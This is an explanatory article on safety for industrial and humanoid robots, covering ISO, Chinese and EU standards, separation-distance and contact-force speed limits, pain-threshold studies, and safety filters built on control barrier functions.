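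ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* sorts robots into two classes, which determine how reliable their safety functions must be. Class I is for light robots that cannot push hard, and the standard includes a test that measures the greatest force an arm can exert. Other industrial robots are in Class II. The distinction seems sensible, since a small desktop arm does much less damage than a machine that lifts car bodies when a safety function fails.

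The new edition is also more explicit about the safety functions themselves. They include:

- the emergency stop, which a person triggers;
- the protective stop, an automatic halt from which the robot can resume work;
- monitoring of speed limits;
- limits on how long the robot takes to stop and how far it travels while stopping;
- a restart interlock, which keeps the robot still until someone deliberately resets it;
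- monitored standstill, in which the motors stay powered while the control system checks that the arm does not move.

All of these depend on measurable quantities or on somebody pressing a button. None requires the robot to recognise what it is holding.

Both parts now have requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. An intruder can remove a protection without going near the gate by raising the speed limit in a robot's settings. The testing company SGS said in a press release that it had checked a series of DOBOT robot arms against these requirements in February 2026. It said the assessment included access control, software updates and the protection of the robot's configuration.

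ISO has also moved most of the rules for robots that work without a fence into Part 2 from a separate 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066. These rules allow two main kinds of protection. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it below limits for each part of the body. Work on the limits continues, and DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a notice from the German standards institute, lists a new standard on biomechanical thresholds that the responsible committee began in June 2025.

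ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" in either part. Only an application can be collaborative, and an application includes the robot, the tool, the workpiece and the task. A slow, padded arm may be safe to work beside when it hands over foam blocks, but it is not safe with a scalpel in its gripper, even at the same speed and force. Sellers have been slower to drop the term, and SGS's announcement still calls DOBOT's machines collaborative robots.

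With this rule, ISO partly accepts the argument from context. It recognizes that speed and force alone do not determine whether a robot is safe, but it leaves the judgement to the person who designs the application.

### Robots in homes and public places

ISO 10218 does not apply to consumer products, service robots that the public can reach, or medical and healthcare robots. It assumes a workplace where the public has restricted access or none and the people near the robot are working adults, which excludes children, most frail elderly people and passers-by. It also leaves out the hazards of an arm travelling on a mobile platform. The American standards body ANSI suggests in *ISO 10218-1:2025—Robots And Robotic Devices Safety* that the standard's principles can still be useful for other robots, but principles are harder to test than requirements.

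The main standard for robots outside industry is ISO 13482. The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), applies to ground robots that travel no faster than 20 km/h and excludes toys, medical devices and military robots. It is mainly concerned with injury to people, but where appropriate it also protects domestic animals and property as "safety-related objects".

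Well before household humanoids went on sale, *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard, 2021) identified gaps in how the 2014 edition covers robots among the public and called for a new standard. ISO has since drafted a second edition, which covers service robots in personal and commercial use. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the final draft entered the formal approval stage in July 2025. It was still at that stage in June 2026.

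Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision leaves out the hardest part. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety depends on more than the machine because a person and a robot continually change each other's behaviour. For example, an elderly man might step backwards when a robot approaches and trip over a rug, even though the robot never touched him and may have kept to every speed limit. Lee objects that the standard acknowledges such hazards but has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for them.

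IEEE Spectrum's introduction to the interview seems to overstate the criticism by claiming that the update sets no limits and proposes no testing methods. The 2024 draft has sections on verification for most of its hazards, including collisions, and for "autonomous decisions and actions". It also has a mandatory annex on how reliable safety functions must be, and examples of how to evaluate braking distance and robots that board lifts. Lee's own, narrower criticism is more convincing, because measuring a braking distance is much easier than testing whether a robot will startle someone. His complaint about enforcement seems misplaced, though, because enforcement is the job of regulators and a standards committee cannot fine anyone.

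Lee also asks whose way of walking the committee should treat as normal. A robot that allows for the reactions of a healthy forty-year-old may be dangerous to someone with Parkinson's disease. He points out that older adults, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. This matters because the approach depends on people foreseeing hazards, and a committee will foresee more of them if it hears from the people who will live with the robots.

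He rejects the obvious remedy of restricting where the robot may operate. He argues that children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home, so a robot that is safe only with healthy adults in tidy rooms is not really a domestic humanoid. Such a robot might still be useful, however. A machine that carries laundry at walking pace and stops whenever anyone comes close would disappoint people who want a humanoid that can do a butler's work, but its safety would be much easier to assess.

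### Robots that fall over when the power goes

No existing standard fully covers a humanoid in a factory. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, ISO 3691-4 (on driverless industrial trucks) excludes robots that have to balance, and ISO 13482 does not cover industry. Yet such robots are already used in industrial facilities.

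The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for dynamically stable robots, which stay upright only by continuous active control and may fall if someone cuts the power. Franklin said the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, since the machines vary in number of arms and legs and some have wheels. The committee therefore defined the standard's scope by the need for active balance, which includes two-legged robots, robot dogs and balancing robots on wheels.

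ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. In June 2026 ISO listed the project, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, as a committee draft under consultation, which is still an early stage. Franklin said the target for publication was May 2028, which she called fast for her field. European bodies also plan to adopt the text, and according to DIN that work began in January 2026.

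Once published, the standard will apply only in workplaces where the public is excluded or restricted, and it will not cover robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. It will also cover only the robot itself. A separate second part, to be published later, will cover how to integrate one into a workplace. A company that buys humanoids for its warehouse in 2027 will probably have to assemble its own safety case from standards written for other machines.

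*The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather's presentation for the standards organisation ASTM, lists other risks that existing standards overlook, including untrained users and a robot's emotional influence on people. ISO 25785-1 will not settle these for the home. ISO's working draft *Robotics — Safety requirements* may help to connect the industrial and domestic rules because it contains requirements common to both. Sárosi found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind humanoid technology, and that few of the studies in his review addressed this.

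Companies that use ordinary industrial mobile robots have more guidance than some other users. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that A3 has just added a standard on what these companies must do when operating the robots day to day. This is useful because a maker's careful design can fail if the warehouse manager later moves the shelves.

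### China's plan for humanoids

China is developing standards specifically for humanoid robots. A draft guideline from its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry invited public comments from August 25 to September 23, 2026.

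An expert committee under the same ministry had already presented a national framework with six parts, one of them on safety and ethics, according to *КМГ*, a report that the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa relayed from China Media Group. The new draft would add methods for grading humanoids' abilities, unique identifiers for robots, and assessments of their social impact. For industry, it proposes requirements on how well humanoids operate in structured and partly structured environments.

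Much of this is industrial policy. The draft is meant to guide product development and large-scale use as well as safety, and China wants the capacity to deploy 10,000 humanoids by the end of 2026. But some of the items could help with safety. Unique identifiers would make it easier to trace a robot after an accident, and a capability grade might discourage an owner from giving a robot a job it cannot do safely.

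The Chinese draft also defines its subject differently from ISO. It covers AI-driven machines with human-like forms and capabilities that can carry out complex tasks autonomously. ISO's definition includes a robot dog that collapses without power, but China's apparently does not. China's would include a humanoid torso on a broad wheeled base, which ISO's would exclude because it stays upright when switched off. ISO's definition seems better for preventing injury, because the danger comes from the robot falling, whatever it looks like. China's may be better suited to other problems, such as users trusting a robot too much because it looks human.

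No national plan or international committee has yet produced a finished safety standard for humanoids in the home. China's 100 standards are a target, and how much they protect people will depend on the limits and tests in each document.

### European law and machines that learn

In the EU, some of these requirements have legal force. On January 20, 2027, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive. It has special rules for safety components whose behaviour evolves, fully or partly, through machine learning. An example would be a camera system that keeps adjusting itself to new images and stops a robot when it detects a person.

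The maker cannot certify such a component alone; an independent testing organisation, which EU law calls a notified body, has to assess it. By contrast, the maker of a light curtain can certify its own product if it follows European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The law thus makes a simple reactive mechanism easier to sell than a learned one, which is reasonable because the learned one is much harder to check.

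The regulation also prohibits machines with evolving behaviour from acting beyond the task and space the maker has defined. If software carries out a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data available for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. The maker's risk assessment must include foreseeable changes in behaviour after the sale.

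The rules are less clear for a network that engineers train once and then freeze. Its behaviour came from machine learning but no longer evolves, so a maker might argue that it needs no outside assessment. That would be odd from a safety point of view, because a frozen network can also fail to recognise a crouching child, although its fixed behaviour makes it easier to test.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act classed an AI system as high-risk if it served as a safety component in a product that needs outside assessment under certain EU laws, including machinery law. High-risk systems face duties such as those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 or, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).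 Lawmakers also wanted to reduce the overlap between the AI Act and product-safety laws. Robot makers will therefore have to deal with the Machinery Regulation first.

A robot that sorts bolts can easily stay within a defined task and space. A general household robot fits this rule less easily, because people will buy it for chores its maker never listed. The maker could define the task as "housework", which would satisfy the wording but give an assessor almost no information about the hazards. Or the maker could sell the robot with a short list of assessed chores and add others as the company learns to make them safe, much as 1X has done with cooking. The second option is slower and less exciting, but it gives assessors something they can check.

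## How do distance, speed and force limits prevent injury?

Both main methods for robots that work without a fence limit the robot's speed. Speed and separation monitoring bases the limit on the distance to the nearest person, and power and force limiting bases it on the force permitted on the body part the robot might hit.

### Stopping before a person arrives

Suppose a person walks straight towards a robot arm while the arm moves towards them. The robot has to start stopping before their combined movement closes the gap. The smallest gap that allows this is the protective separation distance, which *Safe physical HRI* (2019) adds up from these parts:

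- the distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes;
- the distance the robot travels while it reacts, still at full speed;
- the distance it travels while braking;
- a margin for how far a hand or arm can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it;
- a margin for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

As a formula:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

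Here *v*ₕ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the human and the robot, *T*ᵣ is the robot's reaction time, *T*ₛ is its braking time, *B* is its braking distance, *C* is the margin for intrusion and *Z* is the margin for measurement errors.

If nothing measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds, with margins totalling 0.2 metres. The person walks 0.64 metres in the 0.4 seconds the robot takes to stop. The robot travels 0.10 metres while it reacts. Its average speed during braking is half its starting speed, so it travels another 0.15 metres. The protective distance is therefore 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20, or 1.09 metres.

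More than half of this distance comes from the person's walking, so even a slow robot needs a lot of room. In *Safe physical HRI*, the robot took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop, and the person could walk 0.85 metres in that time. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates a total of about 0.8 metres for a small arm moving at only 0.5 m/s.

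The reaction time starts when the person comes within range, not when the robot receives the order to stop. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) therefore counts the time needed to collect the sensor data and process them, possibly on a remote server. If a slower sensor adds 0.2 seconds in the example, the person and the robot both keep moving for that time, so the required distance grows by (1.6 + 1) × 0.2, or 0.52 metres, to 1.61 metres. A more accurate camera can therefore require a larger robot cell if its images take longer to process.

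Very fast sensing can shorten the required distance, but the calculation also needs a realistic braking distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives the example of an arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and needs only 0.236 metres of separation, before the margins for intrusion and for errors in the person's position. The calculation assumes that the arm takes 100 milliseconds to stop but travels only 50 millimetres in that time. If it braked evenly, it would travel 250 millimetres, and the required distance would nearly double. An assessor should measure the braking distance at full speed and with the heaviest load, as in the test of the robot cell's gate.

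### Slowing down instead of stopping

A robot doesn't have to stop dead as soon as someone comes within 1.09 metres. At a lower speed it needs less time and distance to brake, so it can keep working closer to people. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) turns the formula around to give the highest speed allowed at each distance:

*v*ₘₐₓ = √(*v*ₕ² + (*aT*ᵣ)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*)) − *aT*ᵣ − *v*ₕ

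In this version, *S* is the current distance between the person and the robot, *a* is the robot's braking deceleration and *C* covers all the margins. The robot in the example brakes at 3.3 m/s². It may move at up to 1 m/s when the person is 1.09 metres away and up to about 0.5 m/s when they are 0.7 metres away. It must have stopped by the time they are 0.36 metres away. If the person steps back, the robot can speed up again without anyone pressing a button.

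*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that most factories enclose the robot's workspace with a light curtain and stop the robot when anything crosses it. The robot therefore stops even for someone who reaches in at the far end and comes nowhere near the arm. Researchers have developed a less restrictive method, which calculates every position that the person and the robot could reach before the robot stops. The robot may keep moving as long as the two sets of positions do not overlap, even with a person only about 0.2 metres away. This method still relies on conservative limits, because it allows for everything the person could do instead of predicting what they will do. It depends on continuous measurements of the person's whole posture, which are much harder to guarantee than a signal from a light curtain.

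The guarantee also depends on the assumed walking speed. If someone runs at 3 m/s, the protective distance in the example should be 1.65 metres. A robot that starts to react at 1.09 metres could still be moving at nearly 0.6 m/s when they meet, if the margins are fully used up. Even when the method works perfectly, it ensures only that the robot has stopped by the time they meet, so a person who isn't looking can still walk into it.

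### Clamping and free contact

A robot cannot stay a metre away from someone while handing them a part. Power and force limiting therefore allows contact and limits its effects.

Force limits depend heavily on whether the body part can move away. If a robot arm bumps a hand in open space, which engineers call transient contact, the hand recoils and the force ends quickly. If the hand is lying on a steel table, the arm squeezes it against the table, and the force can last until somebody frees the hand. This is called quasi-static contact.

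People can tolerate more force for a moment than for longer. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that ISO/TS 15066 treats contact of less than half a second as transient and allows at least twice the force permitted in longer, quasi-static contact. ISO carried the contact limits over unchanged into its 2025 standard. For the back of the hand, the limit is 280 newtons during the first half second and 140 newtons (about the weight of 14 kilograms) afterwards, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). The higher limit for transient contact does not apply to the skull, forehead or face.

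### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot can control the force of a collision indirectly, by limiting its speed beforehand. To relate force to speed, engineers model the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the moving robot, *m*ᵣ, and the body part, *m*ₕ, and the spring is the flesh, with stiffness *k*.

The robot arrives at speed *v* and the body part is at rest. As the flesh compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force is greatest when both move at the same speed, because the flesh then stops compressing. Momentum is conserved, so this shared speed is *m*ᵣ*v*/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ).

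By that moment the two masses together have lost kinetic energy of ½*μv*². The reduced mass, *μ* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ), is always smaller than either of the two masses. The lost energy is now in the compressed flesh. A spring that pushes with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*, so ½*μv*² = *F*²/2*k*. Putting in the highest permitted force and solving for the speed gives:

*v*ₘₐₓ = *F*ₘₐₓ / √(*μk*)

The robot may therefore move faster if the body part tolerates more force, the flesh is softer, or either mass is smaller. Zanella and colleagues point out that it makes no difference whether the two masses then bounce apart or move on together, because the force has already peaked. ISO/TS 15066 derives the same formula from the unnecessary assumption that they do not bounce apart.

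The technical specification estimates a robot's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. An arm with 18 kilograms of moving parts and a 3-kilogram load has an effective mass of 12 kilograms. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the constants for each body region.

A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. The reduced mass of the hand and the 12-kilogram robot is 0.57 kilograms. The limit for free contact is 280 newtons, so the robot may move at up to 280/√(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.35 m/s. The chest has the same force limit and is only a third as stiff, but its effective mass is 40 kilograms. This raises the reduced mass to 9.2 kilograms and lowers the permitted speed to about 0.58 m/s. The robot has to be slower near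 the chest because the heavier torso moves less than a hand when struck.

The same calculation for other parts of the body gives very different speeds. The last column applies to a trapped body part, which cannot recoil.

| Body part | Quasi-static force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Permitted speed, free (m/s) | Permitted speed, trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
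| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 40 | 2 | 1.22 | 0.23 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 60 | 75 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The limits in the table are relative speeds, so if someone swings a hand towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot may move towards the hand at no more than 0.35 m/s. Someone who walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s exceeds every limit, and the robot's speed control cannot prevent this.

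### A hand against a table

A trapped hand behaves as if its mass were infinite, because the table stops it from moving. The reduced mass then equals the robot's mass, and the flesh absorbs almost all of the robot's energy. With the quasi-static limit of 140 newtons, the permitted speed drops to 140/√(12 × 75,000), or 0.15 m/s, a ninth of the speed for a free hand.

Zanella and colleagues criticise ISO/TS 15066 for not making this change to the mass. The specification lowers the force limit for quasi-static contact but still calculates as though the body part could recoil. For the hand in the example, this would allow 0.68 m/s, more than four times the speed allowed when the hand is modelled as trapped. They find the largest discrepancies for the neck, arms and hands, which are light and so benefit most from being able to recoil. Hands are also the body part most likely to be between a robot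 and a workbench.

The specification is also ambiguous about cases where the robot traps a body part but squeezes it for much less than half a second. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner et al., 2022) shows four ways to interpret the text for this case. Two careful assessors could therefore approve quite different speeds for the same robot. The safest response is to prevent trapping by design, for instance by leaving enough space for a hand between the arm and the table, as in the first step of the risk assessment.

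The robot's effective mass is also uncertain, because it changes with the robot's posture and the direction of the blow. A stretched-out arm is hard to push back along its own length but swings aside easily. Zanella and colleagues report that estimating effective mass as half the moving mass is often too cautious, which slows the robot unnecessarily, but in some postures it underestimates the mass and allows the robot to move too fast. A controller can calculate the effective mass for each posture if it has an accurate model of the arm and its load and can predict the direction of contact.

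### How a robot notices that it has touched someone

In the spring model, the robot's mass coasts into the person. A real arm also has motors, and if they keep pushing towards the programmed position after contact, the force keeps growing. Each further millimetre into a trapped hand adds about 75 newtons, so the robot has less than two millimetres to stop. It therefore has to detect the contact as well as approach slowly.

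Many arms do this by comparing the torque at each joint with the torque that the movement should require. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's equation of motion for an arm can be rearranged to show the difference:

*τ*ₑₓₜ = *M*(*q*)*q̈* + *C*(*q*, *q̇*)*q̇* + *G*(*q*) − *u*

The first three terms are the torques needed to accelerate the arm's mass, to balance the forces that arise from its rotation, and to hold it up against gravity. The last, *u*, is the torque the motors supply. Some arms measure it with sensors in the joints, and others estimate it from the motor current. If nothing is touching the arm and the model is perfect, the difference *τ*ₑₓₜ is zero. If *τ*ₑₓₜ exceeds a threshold, the controller treats it as contact and either triggers a protective stop or makes the arm yield.

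Acceleration is difficult to measure cleanly, so in the 2000s Alessandro De Luca and colleagues, working with a lightweight arm from the German Aerospace Center, tracked the arm's momentum instead. If the momentum changes in a way that the motors and gravity do not account for, something else must have pushed the arm.

The threshold is a compromise between sensitivity and false alarms, because friction and an inaccurate model make the difference vary even when nobody is near. If the threshold is 5 newton-metres, a hand pushing the arm half a metre from the joint's axis reaches it with 10 newtons. Five centimetres from the axis, reaching it takes 100 newtons, so a finger caught close to a joint can be pressed much harder before the threshold is reached at that joint. An incorrect load setting also causes errors. If the robot is holding a kilogram that is missing from its model, 0.8 metres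 from the joint, gravity alone adds nearly 8 newton-metres to the difference.

Arms of this kind typically repeat the comparison about a thousand times a second and can detect a hard blow within a few milliseconds. Braking takes longer, because the motors have to overcome the arm's momentum. In the spring model, the force on a free hand peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact, before the arm can slow down much, and the force on a chest peaks after about 30. The speed limit therefore has to protect the person from the first blow, while contact detection protects them from what follows, especially a lasting squeeze.

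This is a reason for caution about Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's own proposal. Their controller makes the arm yield to a push as if it were lighter, and they use this lower mass in the formula to justify a higher speed. They report higher speeds in simulations of two arms. But in the first few milliseconds of a collision, a person feels the arm's physical mass because the controller has hardly had time to act. The proposal seems more promising for soft, heavy parts of the body than for hands, and it would need measurements of real collisions before anyone relied on it.

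### Pain tests on volunteers

The formula is only as accurate as its force limits. Engineers cannot injure people to find these limits, so they mostly measure the pressure at which pain begins, assuming that pain starts before injury.

The largest contribution to the current limits came from pain tests at the University of Mainz. The German statutory accident insurers (DGUV) paid for the tests and summarized them in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The volunteers were 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers. A machine pressed a probe against each of 29 places on the body with steadily increasing force until the volunteer reported pain. A pressure-sensitive film on the probe recorded how the force was distributed. Three rounds of tests produced 12,047 measurements.

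Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons, but the most sensitive tenth reported pain at 9 newtons or less and the least sensitive tenth only at 26 or more. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, and the corresponding figures were 35 and 102. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference.

The measurements caused 16 minor bruises, at the pelvis, thigh or calf. That is about one bruise per 750 measurements, which supports the assumption that pain usually, but not always, starts before injury. DGUV warns that the results do not transfer readily to sick people, and the study included no children and nobody older than 66. A force that only begins to hurt a metalworker might injure a frail person with brittle bones, or a frail person might feel pain late because of nerve damage. This gap is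 tolerable for a factory, but with a home robot it affects the people most likely to need protection.

The limits also do not prevent pain, and are better understood as a safeguard against injury. ISO/TS 15066 sets its pressure limits for clamping at the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so a contact at the limit would have hurt about three in four of them.

Mainz supplied only the pressures for a slow squeeze from a small, fairly hard surface. The limits for blunt contact and for impacts, including those used in the hand and chest calculations, rest on much weaker evidence. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* explains that older limits came from published literature and scattered laboratory tests. According to Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German factory automation research institute, most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 are provisional because the committee had no complete set of verified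 values when it published them.

Fraunhofer IFF has since tested impacts and squeezes on more than 100 people. In the impact tests, a pendulum struck the volunteers a little faster each time until they said it hurt. They wore sleep masks and headphones so they could not brace themselves. None of the tests caused an injury. Doctors ruled out tests on the muscle at the side of the neck because of the nerves there, so the proposed limit for that spot is an estimate.

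The results suggest that some current limits are too high. For a blunt impact on the breastbone, the researchers proposed a limit of 110 newtons, compared with 280 in ISO/TS 15066. In the spring model, this would reduce the permitted speed at the chest from 0.58 to 0.23 m/s. For the back of the hand, they proposed 250 newtons, close to the current 280. Their early findings also suggest that bruising and swelling start at roughly three times the force at which pain begins. On that estimate, a 280-newton blow to the breastbone would hurt most people but fall slightly short of bruising them.

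They also repeated the Mainz squeezing test with the same type of probe on eleven people and got much lower pressures. At the abdomen, the 90th-percentile pressure was 49 newtons per square centimetre, compared with 335 in the Mainz data. The group was small, but a separate study of 90 men also found lower pressures than Mainz at most of the body sites it tested. The pressure limits probably need revising for soft parts of the body.

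### Crash tests and knives

Pain tests show where discomfort starts, but not how badly a robot can injure someone. In *Requirements for Safe Robots* (2009), Sami Haddadin, Alin Albu-Schäffer and Gerd Hirzinger of the German Aerospace Center describe running robots into crash-test dummies at a German automobile club's test facility. They first used their own lightweight arm, at up to 2 m/s, and then industrial robots, the largest of which weighed more than two tonnes. They rated the impacts with the car industry's head injury criterion, which combines how hard the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts.

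Blunt impacts at 2 m/s scored far below the level associated with serious head injury, and the robot's mass hardly mattered as long as the head was free to move. In the spring model, this is because once the robot is much heavier than the head, the reduced mass is close to the mass of the head, and a still heavier robot changes little. Replacing the 12-kilogram robot with a two-tonne one would lower the permitted speed for a free head by only about 14%. If the head is against a wall, the same change would lower the permitted speed to about a thirteenth of its original value. The tests therefore don't show that heavy robots are safe in tight spaces.

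The formula permits only 0.13 m/s at the face, even though 2 m/s is survivable. Its limit is based on the start of pain, while the 2 m/s figure concerns serious brain injury. The head injury criterion is also a poor guide to many injuries between these two extremes. It was designed for car crashes and does not measure the risk of a broken cheekbone or a cut. The researchers found that facial bones could break in impacts that it rates as harmless.

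For *Soft-Tissue Injury in Robotics* (2010), Haddadin and colleagues fitted the lightweight arm with a screwdriver, a scalpel, scissors and kitchen knives, and had it stab and cut silicone and a pig's leg. Without contact detection, the arm could drive a blade deep enough to cause a potentially fatal wound. Contact detection made the wounds much shallower, and in some tests it kept the tool from breaking the skin. The researchers were confident enough to repeat a test on a volunteer's arm.

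These experiments show that detecting contact quickly can reduce injury, even from a tool that the force limits were never meant to cover. But dead pig tissue is an imperfect stand-in for a living person, and the arm had unusually good torque sensors. The method is also inherently weaker against very sharp blades, because a scalpel meets so little resistance that the torque may stay below the threshold until the cut is deep.

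### Harms that the limits miss

A sharp object in the gripper can injure someone even at a permitted force, because pressure is force divided by area. A force of 140 newtons on a screwdriver tip with an area of 0.1 square centimetres produces 1,400 newtons per square centimetre, more than seven times the median pressure that hurt the Mainz volunteers' fingertips. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked at a 2016 safety conference whether a force-limited robot with a knife could ever be an acceptable collaborative application. In most cases it should not be. Covering the blade with a sheath whenever the arm moves between cuts, or keeping people at a distance, would be safer than lowering the speed limit.

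Similarly, an arm carrying one of the hot bolts from the earlier example could touch someone's wrist at 0.05 m/s, meet every limit in the table and still burn them. ISO's standard for robot cells covers temperature in a separate clause. An insulated gripper that encloses the bolt would solve most of the problem, even if the robot had no information about the temperature.

The table has no separate value for the eyes, and nobody tested them on volunteers. A rounded fingertip that would be harmless against a cheek could damage an eye. Keeping the arm below head height is the practical solution, but it fails when someone bends down to pick up a screw, and it cannot work for a robot that feeds or shaves people. It also fails to protect children, whose faces are at the height of an adult's hands.

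Distance monitoring has a different weakness, because it protects only the people that the sensors detect. A laser scanner mounted near the floor can find a standing person's legs but miss someone leaning over a table from the side. Most sensors cannot detect someone behind a stack of boxes until that person steps out. Engineers can allow for this by treating every blind corner as if a person were about to emerge from it. The robot in the first example should pass a corner 0.6 metres away at no more than about 0.38 m/s. This works for fixed corners on a factory plan but is harder in a home, where new obstacles may appear, such as a laundry basket left in the hall.

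Detection can also fail without warning. A dirty lens or an unusual posture may cause the sensor to miss a person and give the same reading as it would for an empty room. The distance sensor's performance level therefore matters as much as the formula. Power and force limiting protects even people whom no sensor has detected, and the two methods can back each other up.

A robot can also injure someone after it stops, although both methods assume it is then safe. A two-legged robot may topple when someone halts it, and an arm may stop and lock its brakes with somebody's hand underneath. If the arm traps a hand, the controller should release the pressure or move the arm away, and people nearby need a way to move it by hand if it has lost power.

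### The cost in speed

Conservative limits make robots much slower. Zanella and colleagues calculated permitted speeds for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, without a gripper or load. With full information about the arm's effective mass, and if it can only bump a free hand, the permitted speed is 2.2 m/s on average. With the simpler estimate of its mass, and if the hand could be trapped, the limit falls to 14% of that, or about 0.3 m/s.

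If the robot also cannot tell which part of the body it might hit, it has to assume the face, which limits its speed to 0.10 m/s everywhere. Lack of information about the person can therefore reduce a robot's speed by more than nine-tenths. These calculations are for one arm, but the pattern should apply to others.

Distance monitoring also loses time because the robot slows or stops for people who were never going to touch it. If a passer-by causes a five-second stop once a minute, the robot loses about 8% of its working time. Frequent stops also give workers a reason to bypass the sensor, which leaves them less protected than a slightly less cautious system would.

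Combining the two methods recovers some of the lost time. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) expresses both as limits on the robot's speed, so a controller can use distance monitoring while people are far away and switch to contact limits when they come close. In the running example, the distance rule would force the robot below 0.58 m/s once a person was about 0.75 metres away. If only the chest were within the arm's reach, the robot could continue at that speed instead of stopping. If the face were within reach, it would have to slow to 0.13 m/s but could still finish placing a part.

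To use the higher speed, the robot has to tell a chest from a face and a free hand from one on a table. Zanella and colleagues note that most industrial robots do not adapt in this way, partly because the technology is not yet reliable enough and partly because smaller firms prefer simple, cheap arrangements. Adapting the speed also makes safety depend on the camera. If the camera mistakes a face for a chest, the robot may speed up and injure someone, whereas the same error would not make a robot that always keeps to the speed limit for a face any less safe.

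## Can a safety filter protect people from an untrusted controller?

An engineer can read the program of a bolt-sorting arm and check that it keeps to the speed limit for a trapped hand, but nobody can check a neural network with billions of parameters this way. A safety filter instead checks each command the controller proposes, whether the controller is a neural network, an untested program or a person with a joystick. The filter is a small separate layer that uses a model of the robot and the people nearby to predict what the command would do. If the command is provably safe under the model, the filter passes it to the motors. Otherwise, the filter changes it as little as possible to make it safe.

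With a safety filter, engineers have to verify only the filter, and they can replace the controller without repeating the verification. But the proof applies to a model of the room, so the filter protects people only to the extent that the model matches the real room.

### Safe sets and control barrier functions

A filter needs a definition of safety that a computer can evaluate many times a second. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) of the state *x* of the robot and the person, and define the safe set as all states in which *h*(*x*) is zero or more. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, *h* can be the distance between them minus 0.5 metres.

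It isn't enough to check that *h* is positive now. A robot that is 0.51 metres from someone and moving towards them at 1 m/s is still in the safe set, but it will leave the set a hundredth of a second later. The filter therefore also limits how quickly *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* + *γh* ≥ 0

The constant *γ* is called the gain. The condition lets *h* fall quickly when the robot is far from the person and *h* is large, but doesn't let it fall at all at the minimum distance, where *h* is zero. As long as the robot's commands satisfy the condition, *h* shrinks no faster than *h*(0)*e*^(−*γt*), which approaches zero but never reaches it. A function *h* is a control barrier function if, in every state in the safe set, the robot has at least one command that satisfies the condition.

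Suppose a robot moves along a straight track, the gain is 1 per second and a person is 2 metres away. Then *h* is 1.5 metres, and the distance may shrink by up to 1.5 metres per second. If the person stands still, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 m/s. If the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the robot must retreat at 0.1 m/s or more.

At each time step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. If *u*₀ is the proposed command, the filter finds the command *u* that

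minimises ‖*u* − *u*₀‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* + *γh* ≥ 0 and the limits of the motors.
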